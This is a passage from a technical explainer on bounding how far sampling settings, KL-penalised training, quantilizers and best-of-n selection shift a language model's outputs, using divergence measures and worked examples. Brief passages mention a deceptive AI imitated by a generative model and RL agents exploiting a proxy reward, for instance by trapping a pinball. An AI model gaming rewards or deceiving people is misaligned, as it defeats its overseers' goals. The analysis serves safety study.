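The proof again uses Cauchy-Schwarz. TV is half the average of |r − 1| under the reference distribution, and that average is at most the square root of the average of (r − 1)². The bound is 0.50 for the tilted distribution. Once chi-squared reaches 4, the bound is at least 1, the maximum value of TV, so it gives no information in the one-in-a-million example, even though TV is only 0.01 there.

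If the maximum ratio of new to reference probability is c, TV is at most 1 − 1/c. Every output's reference probability is at least 1/c times its new probability, so the distributions overlap by at least 1/c.

The three ratio-based measures also limit one another:

KL ≤ ln(1 + chi-squared) ≤ ln c

Van Erven and Harremoës explain this through Rényi divergence, a family of measures with a parameter called the order. KL has order 1, ln(1 + chi-squared) has order 2, and ln c is the limit as the order goes to infinity. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises. For the tilted distribution, the three values are 0.38, 0.70 and 1.93. Combining KL ≤ ln(1 + chi-squared) with the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality gives TV ≤ √(chi-squared / (1 + chi-squared)). This bound is lower than ½ √(chi-squared) once chi-squared exceeds 3, and it always stays below 1, the maximum possible TV.

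A cap on the maximum ratio is therefore the strongest of these conditions. If c is at most 2, then chi-squared is at most 1, KL is at most 0.69 nats and TV is at most 0.5. But a small chi-squared does not imply a small maximum ratio. For example, an output whose probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸ has a ratio of 10,000 but adds only about 0.0001 to chi-squared.

A cap on each token's ratio is much weaker for long texts, because the ratios multiply. With a cap of 1.01 per token, a response of 1,000 tokens can still become about 21,000 times as probable, and the limit on KL is about 10 nats.

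### Why a small TV does not limit KL

TV alone puts no upper limit on KL. Suppose the new system returns, with probability 0.0001, a response that the reference system never returns. TV can then be as low as 0.0001, but KL is infinite.

Even when no output is impossible under the reference distribution, KL can grow without limit as TV shrinks. *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2024) constructs an example in which KL is always finite. The reference is a narrow normal distribution, and the new distribution is a mixture that draws from a much wider one with small probability q and from the narrow one otherwise. TV is at most q, while KL is about 1/(2√q). If q is 0.0001, the wide distribution is 1,000 times as wide as the narrow one, and KL is about 49 nats or more. KL is this large because most draws from the wide distribution land where the narrow one has almost no density, which makes their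 likelihood ratios enormous.

Long responses can produce the same effect. If each of about 150 tokens has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. Raising that probability to 0.01 gives a TV of 0.01 and a KL of 1 nat.

Two additional assumptions make a limit possible. One is a minimum reference probability η for every output. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) then gives

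KL ≤ (2/η) × TV²

and *Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* (2024) proves a limit of the same size for chi-squared. In the one-in-a-million example, if no other outcome is rarer than the harmful one, the right-hand side is about 200. This is twice the actual chi-squared and more than 2,000 times the actual KL. For whole responses, η is so small that the formula is useless.

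The other assumption is a cap on the likelihood ratio. Researchers call the resulting limits reverse Pinsker inequalities, and Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, derive many of them. *A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2018) finds the best possible limit when TV and both the smallest and the largest ratio are known. A simpler version needs only the largest:

KL ≤ TV × c ln c / (c − 1)

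For the one-in-a-million outcome, this gives 0.092 nats, close to the actual 0.082.

Only outputs with large probability ratios can make KL much larger than the squared Hellinger distance. This distance is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities, and it is never more than twice TV. *The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm* (2026) proves that KL stays within a constant multiple of the squared Hellinger distance exactly when the part of KL that comes from outputs with ratios above 4 does.

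### The order of the arguments

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio under the first distribution, so its value depends on the order of the two distributions. All the KL values so far put the new distribution first. The reverse KL averages ln(ref/new) under the reference distribution, so it gives almost no weight to a harm that was rare there.

In the one-in-a-million example, putting the old distribution first lowers KL from 0.082 to 0.010 nats. If the harm had started at one in a trillion, KL with the new distribution first would be 0.22 nats, but the reversed value would still be 0.010. The reversed KL is therefore poorly suited to detecting new rare harms.

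The reversed KL can also be large when a change does no harm. If a perfect filter removes response D from the medical system, KL is only 0.01 nats with the new distribution first. With the reference distribution first, KL is infinite, because the reference system can return D and the filtered system cannot.

Chi-squared depends even more strongly on the order of the distributions. In the one-in-a-million example, swapping them reduces it from about 100 to about 0.01. Gibbs and Su warn that authors differ in the order they use, so a reader should check which distribution is in the denominator before relying on a reported value.

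### Computing the measures

An operator can estimate KL by drawing responses from the new system, computing the ratio of each response's probability under the new system to its probability under the old one, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The same data also give an estimate of chi-squared, which equals the average ratio under the new distribution minus 1.

The accuracy of a chi-squared estimate depends on which system supplies the samples. In 10,000 draws from the reference system, the one-in-a-million outcome has a 99 percent chance of not appearing, and the estimate would then be about 0.0001 instead of 100. The same number of draws from the new system would contain the outcome about 100 times. But even samples from the new system will usually miss an outcome that is still very rare after its probability has grown a lot.

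This makes the maximum ratio the hardest of the four to measure. The largest ratio in a sample is only a lower limit on c, because an unsampled response may have a larger one. *Function-space regularized Rényi divergences* (2022), which calls ln c the "worst-case regret", offers a formula that avoids estimating the likelihood ratio directly, but it requires a search over a large family of functions. Operators can get an upper limit on c when the procedure itself limits the ratio. For example, best-of-n sampling cannot make a response more than n times as probable, because the response can be selected only if at least one of the n draws produces it.

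The ratio of a single sampled token is a poor substitute for the maximum. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, limits the incentive to change a sampled token's probability once its ratio leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) share Mao and colleagues' objection to such rules. In their example, PPO blocks a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 but permits a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 because its ratio, 0.81, is within the range. They propose limiting TV or KL instead, and approximate these from a few tokens to avoid storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

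This objection does not apply to the maximum ratio. If one token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the combined probability of the others rises from 0.01 to 0.20, so at least one of them becomes at least 20 times as probable. The maximum ratio over all tokens shows this change, but the ratio for the sampled token does not.

| Measure | Limit on an event of reference probability p | Symmetric? | Protects against rare harms? | Access needed |
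|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | p + TV | Yes | No, since any event can gain up to TV | Samples from either system, with their probabilities under both |
| KL divergence | The largest x allowed by the two-outcome condition | No | Weakly, since the limit falls very slowly as p falls | Samples from the new system, with their probabilities under both |
| Chi-squared divergence | p + √(chi-squared × p(1 − p)) | No | Partly, since the limit falls with the square root of p | The same as for KL, but rare outputs can make estimates unreliable |
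| Maximum likelihood ratio c | c × p | No | Yes, since the limit falls in proportion to p | The ratio of every possible output, or a proof based on how the procedure works |

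## Temperature, truncation and quantilizers

Settings such as temperature change every output's probability gradually, while cutoffs such as top-p remove some outputs completely and scale up the rest. We can calculate how fast the output distribution changes as a gradual setting is adjusted. For a cutoff, all four measures have simple formulas that depend only on the total probability of the outputs it keeps.

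### How fast total variation distance grows

Write p(y; t) for the probability of output y when the setting is t. If the operator moves the setting by a small amount h, TV is half the sum of the absolute changes in these probabilities. Three steps turn this into a rate:

1. For small h, the probability of y changes by about h times its derivative with respect to t.
2. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. The derivative of p(y; t) is therefore p(y; t) times the derivative of ln p(y; t).
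3. A sum weighted by p(y; t) is an average under the distribution at setting t.

Putting these together gives

TV ≈ h × ½ × the average, at setting t, of |derivative of ln p(y; t)|

The approximation becomes exact in the limit as h shrinks. For a larger move, the operator can bound TV by dividing the path into many small steps and adding up their distances, because TV obeys the triangle inequality. If the rate never exceeds R along the path, TV is at most R times the total change in the setting.

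A steering controller provides a check. Its angle follows a normal distribution whose mean is the setting and whose standard deviation is σ. The derivative of the log density with respect to the setting is the deviation from the mean divided by σ². The average absolute deviation is about 0.8σ, so the average absolute derivative is about 0.8/σ, and the rate is half of that, about 0.4/σ. This matches the earlier figure of 0.4 times the distance between the means in standard deviations.

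The formula requires every output's density to change smoothly, so it fails for the controller that picks angles uniformly from a range half a degree wide. Inside the range the log density is constant, so the formula gives a rate of zero. But moving the range by a tenth of a degree produces a TV of 0.2, all of it from the edges, where the density jumps.

### The rate for exponential tilting

In symbols, exponential tilting with strength t gives an output with score s(y) the following probability, where Z(t) makes the probabilities add up to 1:

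p(y; t) = ref(y) × exp(t × s(y)) / Z(t)

At t = 0 this is the reference distribution. The logarithm of p(y; t) is ln ref(y) + t × s(y) − ln Z(t), and the derivative of ln Z(t) is the mean score at strength t. The derivative of the log probability is therefore the output's score minus the mean score, and

rate of TV = ½ × the average absolute distance between the score and its mean

If the highest and lowest scores are M apart, this rate is at most M/4:

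1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average absolute distance from the mean is at most the standard deviation.
2. The variance is the smallest average squared distance from any fixed point, so it is at most the average squared distance from the midpoint of the score range.
3. No score is more than M/2 from that midpoint. The variance is therefore at most M²/4, and the standard deviation is at most M/2.
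4. Half of M/2 is M/4.

This holds at every strength, so for a change of any size

TV ≤ (M/4) × |change in t|

The tilted distribution in the medical example has t = 1. Raising t to 1.1 gives the following changes.

| Response | t = 1 | t = 1.1 | Difference | Score minus mean at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.171 | 0.148 | −0.024 | −1.45 |
| B | 0.279 | 0.266 | −0.013 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.481 | 0.506 | +0.026 | +0.55 |
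| D (harmful) | 0.069 | 0.080 | +0.011 | +1.55 |

TV is 0.037. The average absolute distance from the mean score is 0.745 at t = 1, so the first-order prediction is ½ × 0.745 × 0.1, which is also 0.037. The general bound, 3/4 × 0.1 = 0.075, is about twice the actual value because it covers the worst case, in which half the probability is on the highest score and half on the lowest. Here most of the probability is on B and C.

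The probability of the harmful response rises from 6.9 to 8.0 percent, a relative increase of 16 percent. The last column shows why. An output's log probability grows at a rate equal to its score minus the mean score, so the highest-scoring output always has the largest relative growth. If that output is harmful, many steps, each with a small TV, can together make it common.

Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, prove a more general result about softmax that also covers tilting. Applied to a change in t, it gives three limits:

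- TV ≤ tanh(M × |change in t| / 4)
- KL ≤ (M × change in t)² / 8
- no output's probability changes by more than a factor of exp(M × |change in t|)

The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) is nearly equal to its argument when the argument is small, and it never exceeds 1, so the bound on TV remains informative after a large change. Between the reference and t = 1, the linear bound is 0.75, the tanh bound is 0.635 and the actual TV is 0.350. The KL bound is 1.125 nats and the actual KL is 0.38, while the bound on the ratio is about 20 and the actual value is 6.9. The KL bound depends on the square of the change, so it is very small for small steps. For the step from 1 to 1.1, it is 0.011 nats and the actual KL is 0.0036.

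### Sampling temperature

At temperature T, a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its raw score divided by T. This is exponential tilting with t = 1/T, where the raw scores play the part of s(y) and the reference gives every token the same probability. An operator who prefers to treat the distribution at T = 1 as the reference can use t = 1/T − 1 instead. The difference between two settings is the same either way:

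TV for the next token ≤ (M/4) × |1/T₁ − 1/T₂|

M is the gap between the highest and lowest raw scores. In Hydari and Iqbal's customer-support example, the raw scores run from −1.0 to 2.5, so M is 3.5. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes 1/T by 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.44 on the TV, compared with an actual TV of 0.18. For a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, M can be large enough to make the bound useless. The rate formula is more useful because it weights each token by its current probability, so tokens with very low raw scores hardly count.

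The limit applies to a single token. Temperature rescales each token's distribution separately, which differs from tilting the distribution of whole responses. An operator who wants a limit for a response of n tokens therefore has to add up the per-token distances, as before.

### The KL penalty in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly, where the reward model is a program that predicts human preferences. To stop the model from drifting too far, developers usually subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Training then aims to maximise

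mean score − β × KL(new, reference)

Some algebra turns this expression into

β × ln Z(1/β) − β × KL(new, tilted)

where "tilted" is the reference distribution tilted with strength 1/β. The new distribution appears only in the last term, which is zero when the new distribution equals the tilted one and negative otherwise. The best possible result of training is therefore exponential tilting with t = 1/β. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives the same family of distributions as the solution when developers cap the KL divergence instead of penalising it. Actual training may stop short of this optimum, so the formula describes what the penalty aims at and not necessarily the model that comes out.

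For the medical example, the optimum changes as follows when the penalty gets weaker.

| Penalty β | Strength t | TV from the reference | Probability of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.069 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.236 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.493 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.885 |

Both temperature and β affect t through their reciprocals, so the same adjustment has a much larger effect at a low setting. Lowering either from 1.0 to 0.9 raises t by 0.11, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 raises t by 5, or 45 times as much. Spacing the settings evenly in 1/T or 1/β therefore gives roughly equal steps.

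### Why greedy decoding can jump

Greedy decoding is the limit of sampling as the temperature approaches zero, where t becomes infinite and the bound on TV disappears. Suppose the two leading tokens have raw scores of 2.00 and 1.99, with all others far behind, and a slightly different calculation raises the second score by 0.02. The effect depends on the temperature.

| Temperature | TV for the next token |
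|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 0.462 |
| Greedy | 1 |

The change would be unnoticeable at temperature 1, but under greedy decoding the sampler switches from always choosing one token to always choosing the other, and the rest of the response continues from different text.

Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the probabilities change by at most 1/(2T) times the change in the raw scores, when both are measured in the same norm. Many earlier papers used a constant twice as large. If only one token's raw score changes, by δ, the TV is at most δ/(4T), which matches Wu and Xu's limit. Nair also shows that no smaller constant would work, so the sensitivity at low temperatures comes from softmax itself and not from weak proofs.

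Changes of this kind occur in ordinary use. Wu and Xu ran the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 prompts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They kept the weights fixed and varied the program that runs them. At high precision, two standard ways of computing attention gave raw scores that all agreed to within 0.0001. At the lower precision BF16, the scores differed more, and the greedy token changed on 8.0 percent of the prompts. Running a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the greedy token on 1.0 percent. These changes were concentrated on prompts where the model's top two tokens were nearly tied, so aggregate checks can miss them.

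A jump cannot occur if the leading token's raw score exceeds every other token's by more than the largest change in any token's score minus the smallest. The gap between two tokens' scores can change by no more than this amount, so the leading token stays ahead. An operator who uses greedy decoding can measure the leading token's margin on the prompts that matter, such as those where the model could either refuse or comply.

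### Keeping only part of the distribution

Suppose that a procedure keeps only the outputs in some set S, which has reference probability q, and draws from them in their original proportions. Each output in S then has the new probability ref(y)/q, and every other output has probability zero. Statisticians call this conditioning on S. The likelihood ratio is 1/q inside S and 0 outside, and this determines all four measures:

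- TV = 1 − q. Only the outputs in S gain probability, and their total rises from q to 1.
- KL = ln(1/q). Every output that the new system can return has a ratio of 1/q, so the average logarithm of the ratio is ln(1/q).
- Chi-squared = 1/q − 1. Under the reference distribution, the squared ratio is 1/q² with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its average is 1/q. Subtracting the square of the mean ratio, which is 1, gives the variance.
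- Maximum likelihood ratio = 1/q.

Conditioning is an extreme case of the inequalities between the measures, because KL, ln(1 + chi-squared) and ln c are all equal and TV equals its upper limit of 1 − 1/c.

### Top-p truncation

Top-p sampling keeps a set of tokens whose total probability is at least p, and usually slightly more. At each sampling step, TV is therefore at most 1 − p, KL is at most ln(1/p), and no token becomes more than 1/p times as probable.

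In the customer-support example, a sampler with p = 0.9 keeps three of the four tokens, with a total probability of 0.981, so TV is 0.019. At p = 0.8 it keeps two, with a total of 0.839, and TV is 0.161.

Between those two settings the output distribution changes abruptly. It stays the same as p rises from 0.8 to 0.838, and then, just below 0.839, the third token enters with a probability of about 0.145. Two settings on either side of that point differ in TV by that amount, however close they are. For any p, some prompts will have a token near the boundary, and a small change in p or in the raw scores can add or remove it.

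Even mild truncation changes the distribution a lot over a long response. If the sampler keeps exactly 98 percent of the probability at every position, it samples from the original distribution conditioned on the set of responses that contain no removed token. For 200 tokens, this set has probability 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.018, so TV is 0.982 and every response that remains possible becomes about 57 times as probable. In practice, the amount kept varies by position, so the probability of each remaining response is multiplied by the product of the renormalization factors at its own positions.

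Whether truncation is good or bad for safety depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in harmful responses. Truncation makes a harmful response impossible if it needs even one removed token. A harmful response made up only of likely tokens becomes more probable, by the same factor as any other response with the same probability mass kept at each step. In the medical example, suppose the operator could truncate whole responses at p = 0.95. The smallest set that reaches this threshold is A, B and C, with a total probability of 0.99. The cutoff removes D, the only harmful response, and TV is 0.01.

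### Quantilizers

A quantilizer also conditions on part of the reference distribution, but it chooses that part by score rather than probability. It ranks the outputs from highest to lowest score and goes down the list until their reference probabilities add up to q. If the last output would take the total past q, the quantilizer counts only as much of that output's probability as it needs to reach q. It then returns a random draw from this top fraction. At q = 1 it is the reference system, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser that returns the highest-scoring output available. Jessica Taylor designed quantilizers to avoid the extreme solutions that a maximiser can find.

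For the medical system, the top fraction at q = 0.25 contains all of D and C and 0.05 of B's 0.30 probability. At q = 0.20, it contains exactly D and C. Dividing these probabilities by q gives the following distributions.

| | Reference | q = 0.25 | q = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| D (harmful) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| TV from the reference | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
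| KL (nats) | 0 | 1.03 | 1.61 |
| Chi-squared | 0 | 2.33 | 4.00 |
| Maximum ratio | 1 | 4 | 5 |

At q = 0.20, the four measures equal the values derived above. At q = 0.25, the cutoff splits B, so the formulas for TV, KL and chi-squared give only upper bounds. For example, TV is 0.60, but the formula gives 0.75. With continuous outputs and no tied scores, the formulas are always exact.

The harmful response has the highest score, so it is always in the top fraction. When q is at least 0.01, its probability is 0.01/q, so at q = 0.01 the system returns only that response.

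Now compare two quantilizers with q smaller than q′. The stricter one returns a draw from the top q/q′ of what the other one returns, so by the same formula

TV = 1 − q/q′

This is exact if the stricter cutoff falls between two outputs, as it does here. Otherwise it is an upper limit. Between q = 0.25 and q = 0.20, TV is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and B's probability falls by that amount. The distance depends on the ratio of the two fractions, so going from 0.25 to 0.24 gives a TV of at most 0.04, while going from 0.02 to 0.01 can give 0.5.

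An operator could set a minimum score instead of a fraction, but this is riskier. A minimum of 2 keeps C and D, and the probability of harm is 5 percent. A minimum of 2.01 keeps only D, and harm is certain. Raising the cutoff by 0.01 therefore produces a distribution at a TV of 0.95 from the previous one. Setting the fraction q avoids such jumps because it fixes how much probability is kept, regardless of where the scores lie.

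To build a quantilizer, an operator can estimate the cutoff score from a sample and then draw from the reference system until an output's score reaches it, which takes 1/q draws on average. Best-of-n sampling with n near 1/q is a common approximation.

### The cost bound and its optimality

Taylor's guarantee concerns a hidden cost, which can be any nonnegative quantity that the score leaves out:

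expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the reference

Because the maximum ratio is 1/q, the expected value of any nonnegative loss is at most 1/q times its value under the reference distribution. As MIRI explains, a system that picks from the top 10 percent has at most 10 times the expected loss of the reference, and one that picks from the top 1 percent has at most 100 times. The operator does not need to know the loss function, and the bound holds even if the score is badly wrong.

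The quantilizer is optimal in a specific sense. Suppose that an operator wants a system whose expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the reference for every possible nonnegative cost. Two facts then single out the quantilizer:

1. Such a system cannot make any output more than 1/q times as probable. If it did, a cost that falls only on that output would break the promise.
2. Among the systems that obey this cap, the quantilizer has the highest mean score. Each output can receive a probability of at most ref(y)/q, and the best way to use up a total probability of 1 is to give the highest-scoring outputs as much as the cap allows.

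Carey adds that a system has no guarantee if it returns an output the reference never produces, since the hidden cost of that output could be anything. Many methods that seem moderate therefore have no guarantee. For example, a system that maximises a weighted sum of the score and the similarity to human behaviour settles on a single action, and if there is a continuum of possible actions, that action has a reference probability of zero.

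The quantilizer's optimality depends on measuring the shift by the maximum ratio. The tilted distribution at t = 1 makes D 6.88 times as probable and has a mean score of 1.45. A quantilizer with the same maximum ratio has q = 0.145 and returns C with probability 0.931 and D with probability 0.069. Its mean score is 2.07, which is much higher for the same probability of harm. But its KL divergence is 1.61 nats, compared with 0.38 for the tilted distribution, and tilting gives the highest mean score at any given KL divergence. An operator who fears rare and unknown harms therefore has a reason to prefer the quantilizer, while one who mainly wants typical outputs to stay typical has a reason to prefer tilting.

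*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a related result for an agent that observes a reward in each state, where the observed reward is false in a few corrupt states. A maximiser may settle in a corrupt state because the observed reward is highest there. The paper's agent first visits every state, then picks at random among those whose observed reward is above a cutoff. In the paper's simplest setting, where the agent can stay in any state it chooses, its average loss compared with the best state is close to zero if few states are corrupt. The best cutoff falls as corruption becomes more common. If the highest reward is 1, the best cutoff is 0.9 when 1 percent of states are corrupt.

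### Where the reference distribution comes from

The strength of the cost bound depends on how often the reference returns harmful outputs. If it does so 1 percent of the time and the operator can accept no more than that, the bound permits no selection. To use q = 0.01 with the same limit, the operator needs a reference that returns at most one harmful output in 10,000.

The blog post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that nobody knows how to write down such a distribution. The natural substitute is a language model trained on human text and told to act as a good person with a certain task. But the model may sometimes imitate a person who only believes they are good. Harder selection also favours outputs that are more unusual under the reference distribution, including those of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant scientist. The post concludes that quantilizing increases a model's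 danger about as much as its power.

A commenter on the post replies that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than a maximiser, not safer than the model they draw from, when the reference is safe and the task does not require much selection. This seems to be the right reading of the theorem, but it means that safety still depends on the reference, and the same commenter considers an unsafe reference a more serious problem than the statistical trade-off. Prinster and colleagues reduce this dependence somewhat. Their method also caps the likelihood ratio, but it sets the cap using data on how often the reference system causes harm. It still needs a reference whose risk is acceptable.

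The post also objects to the amount of computation required. Each halving of q doubles the number of draws and, by the usual measure, adds one bit of optimisation. At q = 0.01, the operator pays for about 100 draws and gets 6.6 bits, and according to the post, a larger model would probably be a better use of the money. The commenter suggests training a second model on the selected outputs, which would replace the repeated draws at each use with a single training run. That model would only approximate the quantilizer, so the bound would not strictly apply to it.

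### Hidden benefits without a limit

The cost bound allows individual costs to be arbitrarily large, as long as their average under the reference is finite and acceptably small. It fails when the hidden quantity can also be an arbitrarily large benefit. Suppose A has a hidden benefit of 2 and D has a hidden cost of 100. These cancel exactly under the reference, since 0.50 × 2 = 0.01 × 100. A quantilizer with q = 0.20 never returns A and returns D with probability 0.05, so its average hidden loss is 5. Multiplying both values by a million leaves the reference average at zero but increases the loss to 5 million.

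Carey states the condition precisely. If no hidden benefit exceeds c and the average hidden loss under the reference is at most k, then the quantilizer's average hidden loss is at most

k/q + c × (1 − q)/q

In the example, k is 0 and c is 2, so the limit is 8 and the actual loss is 5. With no limit on hidden benefits there is no c, and the formula gives nothing. (A comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* puts the limit on the hidden cost instead, but in Carey's theorem it is the benefit that needs one.)

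Carey shows that if hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits do not, either imitating the reference or maximising fully gives the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee. MIRI similarly acknowledges that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Much of human activity may be like this, since small decisions can have large consequences, good or bad. The assumption that favours quantilizers is more plausible for a narrow task in which success has a natural ceiling, such as answering a medical question correctly.

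Carey's experiments do not follow the theory closely. He trained quantilizers on human demonstrations in three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that an agent could exploit. In a pinball game, for example, the proxy was the in-game score, which a player could raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, reinforcement learning agents reached a high proxy reward but did badly on the true objective, and the quantilizers did better. But the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two tasks, including pinball, the only task in which the guarantee applied. They clearly beat imitation only in a task with a hopping robot, at q = 0.01, where no guarantee existed. With three tasks and five training runs per method, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that training errors can matter as much as the theorem's assumptions.

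There is also no standard way to train a quantilizer. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design, and a commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls its training an open problem. If a language model's output distribution can be trusted, repeated sampling already gives a usable approximation, so the remaining problem in that case is establishing that the distribution is trustworthy.

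### Repeated actions

The guarantee covers a single choice. If a system quantilizes m choices separately, each with fraction q, a particular sequence of outputs can become (1/q)ᵐ times as probable.

This is not a problem if the harms from the separate choices add up, because the expected harm from each choice then grows by a factor of at most 1/q, and so does the total. The total can grow by more when harm depends on a combination of choices. Suppose a patient asks the medical system three questions, and detailed answers recommend drugs that are safe alone but dangerous together. Harm then occurs only if all three answers have a score of at least 2. The reference system produces this combination with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. A quantilizer with q = 0.20 produces it every time, which is 125 times as often, although the bound for each single answer is a factor of 5.

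The remedy is to quantilize the whole sequence as one output. With q = 0.20, the dangerous combination has a probability of at most 0.04. But the operator gives up most of the benefit of selection. If the scores of the separate choices are independent and normally distributed, selecting the top 10 percent for each choice raises the average score by about 1.75 standard deviations. Selecting the top 10 percent of sequences of 100 choices raises the average score per choice by only about 0.18 standard deviations.

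A milder q at each step lowers the ratio, but to hold it below 10 for a sequence of 100 choices, the system would have to keep about 97.7 percent of the distribution each time, which is hardly any selection. An operator who knows that costs do not depend on combinations of choices can safely select harder, but the quantilizer was appealing because it required no knowledge of the costs.

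## Best-of-n and soft best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring of n draws from the reference system, without needing a cutoff score or a change to the model. The size of the resulting shift depends mainly on n, and only on n if no two outputs have the same score.

### The distribution of the winner

Only the ranking of the scores decides which candidate wins, so we can replace each score with its quantile u. This is the reference probability of drawing an output that scores no higher. Without ties, the quantile of a single draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The distribution of the winner then follows in three steps:

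1. The winner's quantile is at most u only if all n candidates have a quantile of at most u, which happens with probability uⁿ.
2. The derivative of this probability is the density of the winner's quantile, n × u^(n−1).
3. The reference density of u is 1, so n × u^(n−1) is also the likelihood ratio of an output at quantile u.

With four candidates, an output in the middle of the ranking becomes half as likely, and one at the top becomes four times as likely.

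This density is an exponential tilt of the reference, with strength n − 1 and the logarithm of the quantile as the score, because n × u^(n−1) equals n × exp((n − 1) × ln u). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares the two densities this way to find the scores for which best-of-n and tilting coincide.

All four measures follow from the likelihood ratio:

- The maximum likelihood ratio is n, reached at u = 1.
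- KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The logarithm of the ratio is ln n + (n − 1) × ln u, and ln u has an average of −1/n for the winner.
- Chi-squared = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The average squared ratio under the reference is the integral of n² × u^(2n−2), which is n²/(2n − 1), and subtracting 1 gives the variance.
- TV = n^(−1/(n−1)) × (1 − 1/n). The ratio exceeds 1 for quantiles above u* = n^(−1/(n−1)). The probability of this region rises from 1 − u* to 1 − u*ⁿ, a gain of u* × (1 − 1/n).

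| n | TV | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Maximum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.29 | 4 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 1.84 | 7.26 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 3.62 | 49.3 | 100 |

A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same maximum ratio as best-of-n, but its other distances are larger. At n = 16, its TV is 0.94, its KL is 2.77 nats and its chi-squared is 15. Best-of-n only roughly approximates the quantilizer, because the selected sample falls outside the top sixteenth of the distribution with probability (15/16)¹⁶, or about 0.36. This is also the TV between the two procedures.

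### Adding one more candidate

Going from n candidates to n + 1 changes the density from n × u^(n−1) to (n + 1) × uⁿ. The new density is higher for quantiles above n/(n + 1), so the gain of that region gives

TV = (n/(n + 1))ⁿ / (n + 1)

This is 0.25 when adding the second candidate, 0.082 for the fifth and 0.022 for the seventeenth. For large n it is about 0.37/n. A coupling gives a simpler but looser upper bound. If both systems share their first n candidates, their outputs differ only when the extra candidate wins, which has probability 1/(n + 1).

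More generally, the TV between two settings depends only on the ratio of their n values. The best of 16 is the best of four winners, each chosen from four candidates, so the TV between n = 4 and n = 16 is the same as between n = 1 and n = 4. Every doubling of n gives a TV of 0.25. To space test settings evenly, an operator should therefore double n each time instead of adding a fixed number.

The small shift per candidate can hide a steady rise in harm. In the medical example, the harmful response D has the highest score, so going from n to n + 1 candidates raises its probability by 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ. The second candidate adds 0.0099 and the seventeenth still adds 0.0085. The TV between the distributions for 16 and 17 candidates is also 0.0085, because all of the shifted probability goes to D.

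### The four responses at n = 4

With four candidates, the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.0625, 0.347, 0.551 and 0.039. The probability of harm rises from 1 to 3.9 percent. All the measures are somewhat smaller than the values the formulas give.

| Measure | Four responses | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| KL (nats) | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Chi-squared | 1.16 | 1.29 |
| Maximum ratio | 3.94 | 4 |

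The formulas overestimate because the same response can appear more than once among the candidates. To sample from the reference, a program could draw a number u uniformly from 0 to 1 and return A if u is below 0.5, B up to 0.8, C up to 0.99 and D above that. For best-of-4, it could apply the same rule to the largest of four draws. In both cases the response is the same function of the number used, and applying the same function to two distributions cannot increase any of the four measures between them. The formulas are therefore upper bounds for any system of this kind.

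### The dispute about the KL formula

Many papers on language models treated ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues disproved this with an example of two equally likely outputs, one scoring 0 and the other 1. Best-of-n returns the lower-scoring output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit and gives 3.62 nats at n = 100.

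*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the upper bound to continuous outputs and to scores with ties. The proof assumes that tied outputs keep their reference proportions, which is true if the program returns the first of the tied candidates. Mroueh also shows that the formula is exact when every output has a different score and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function.

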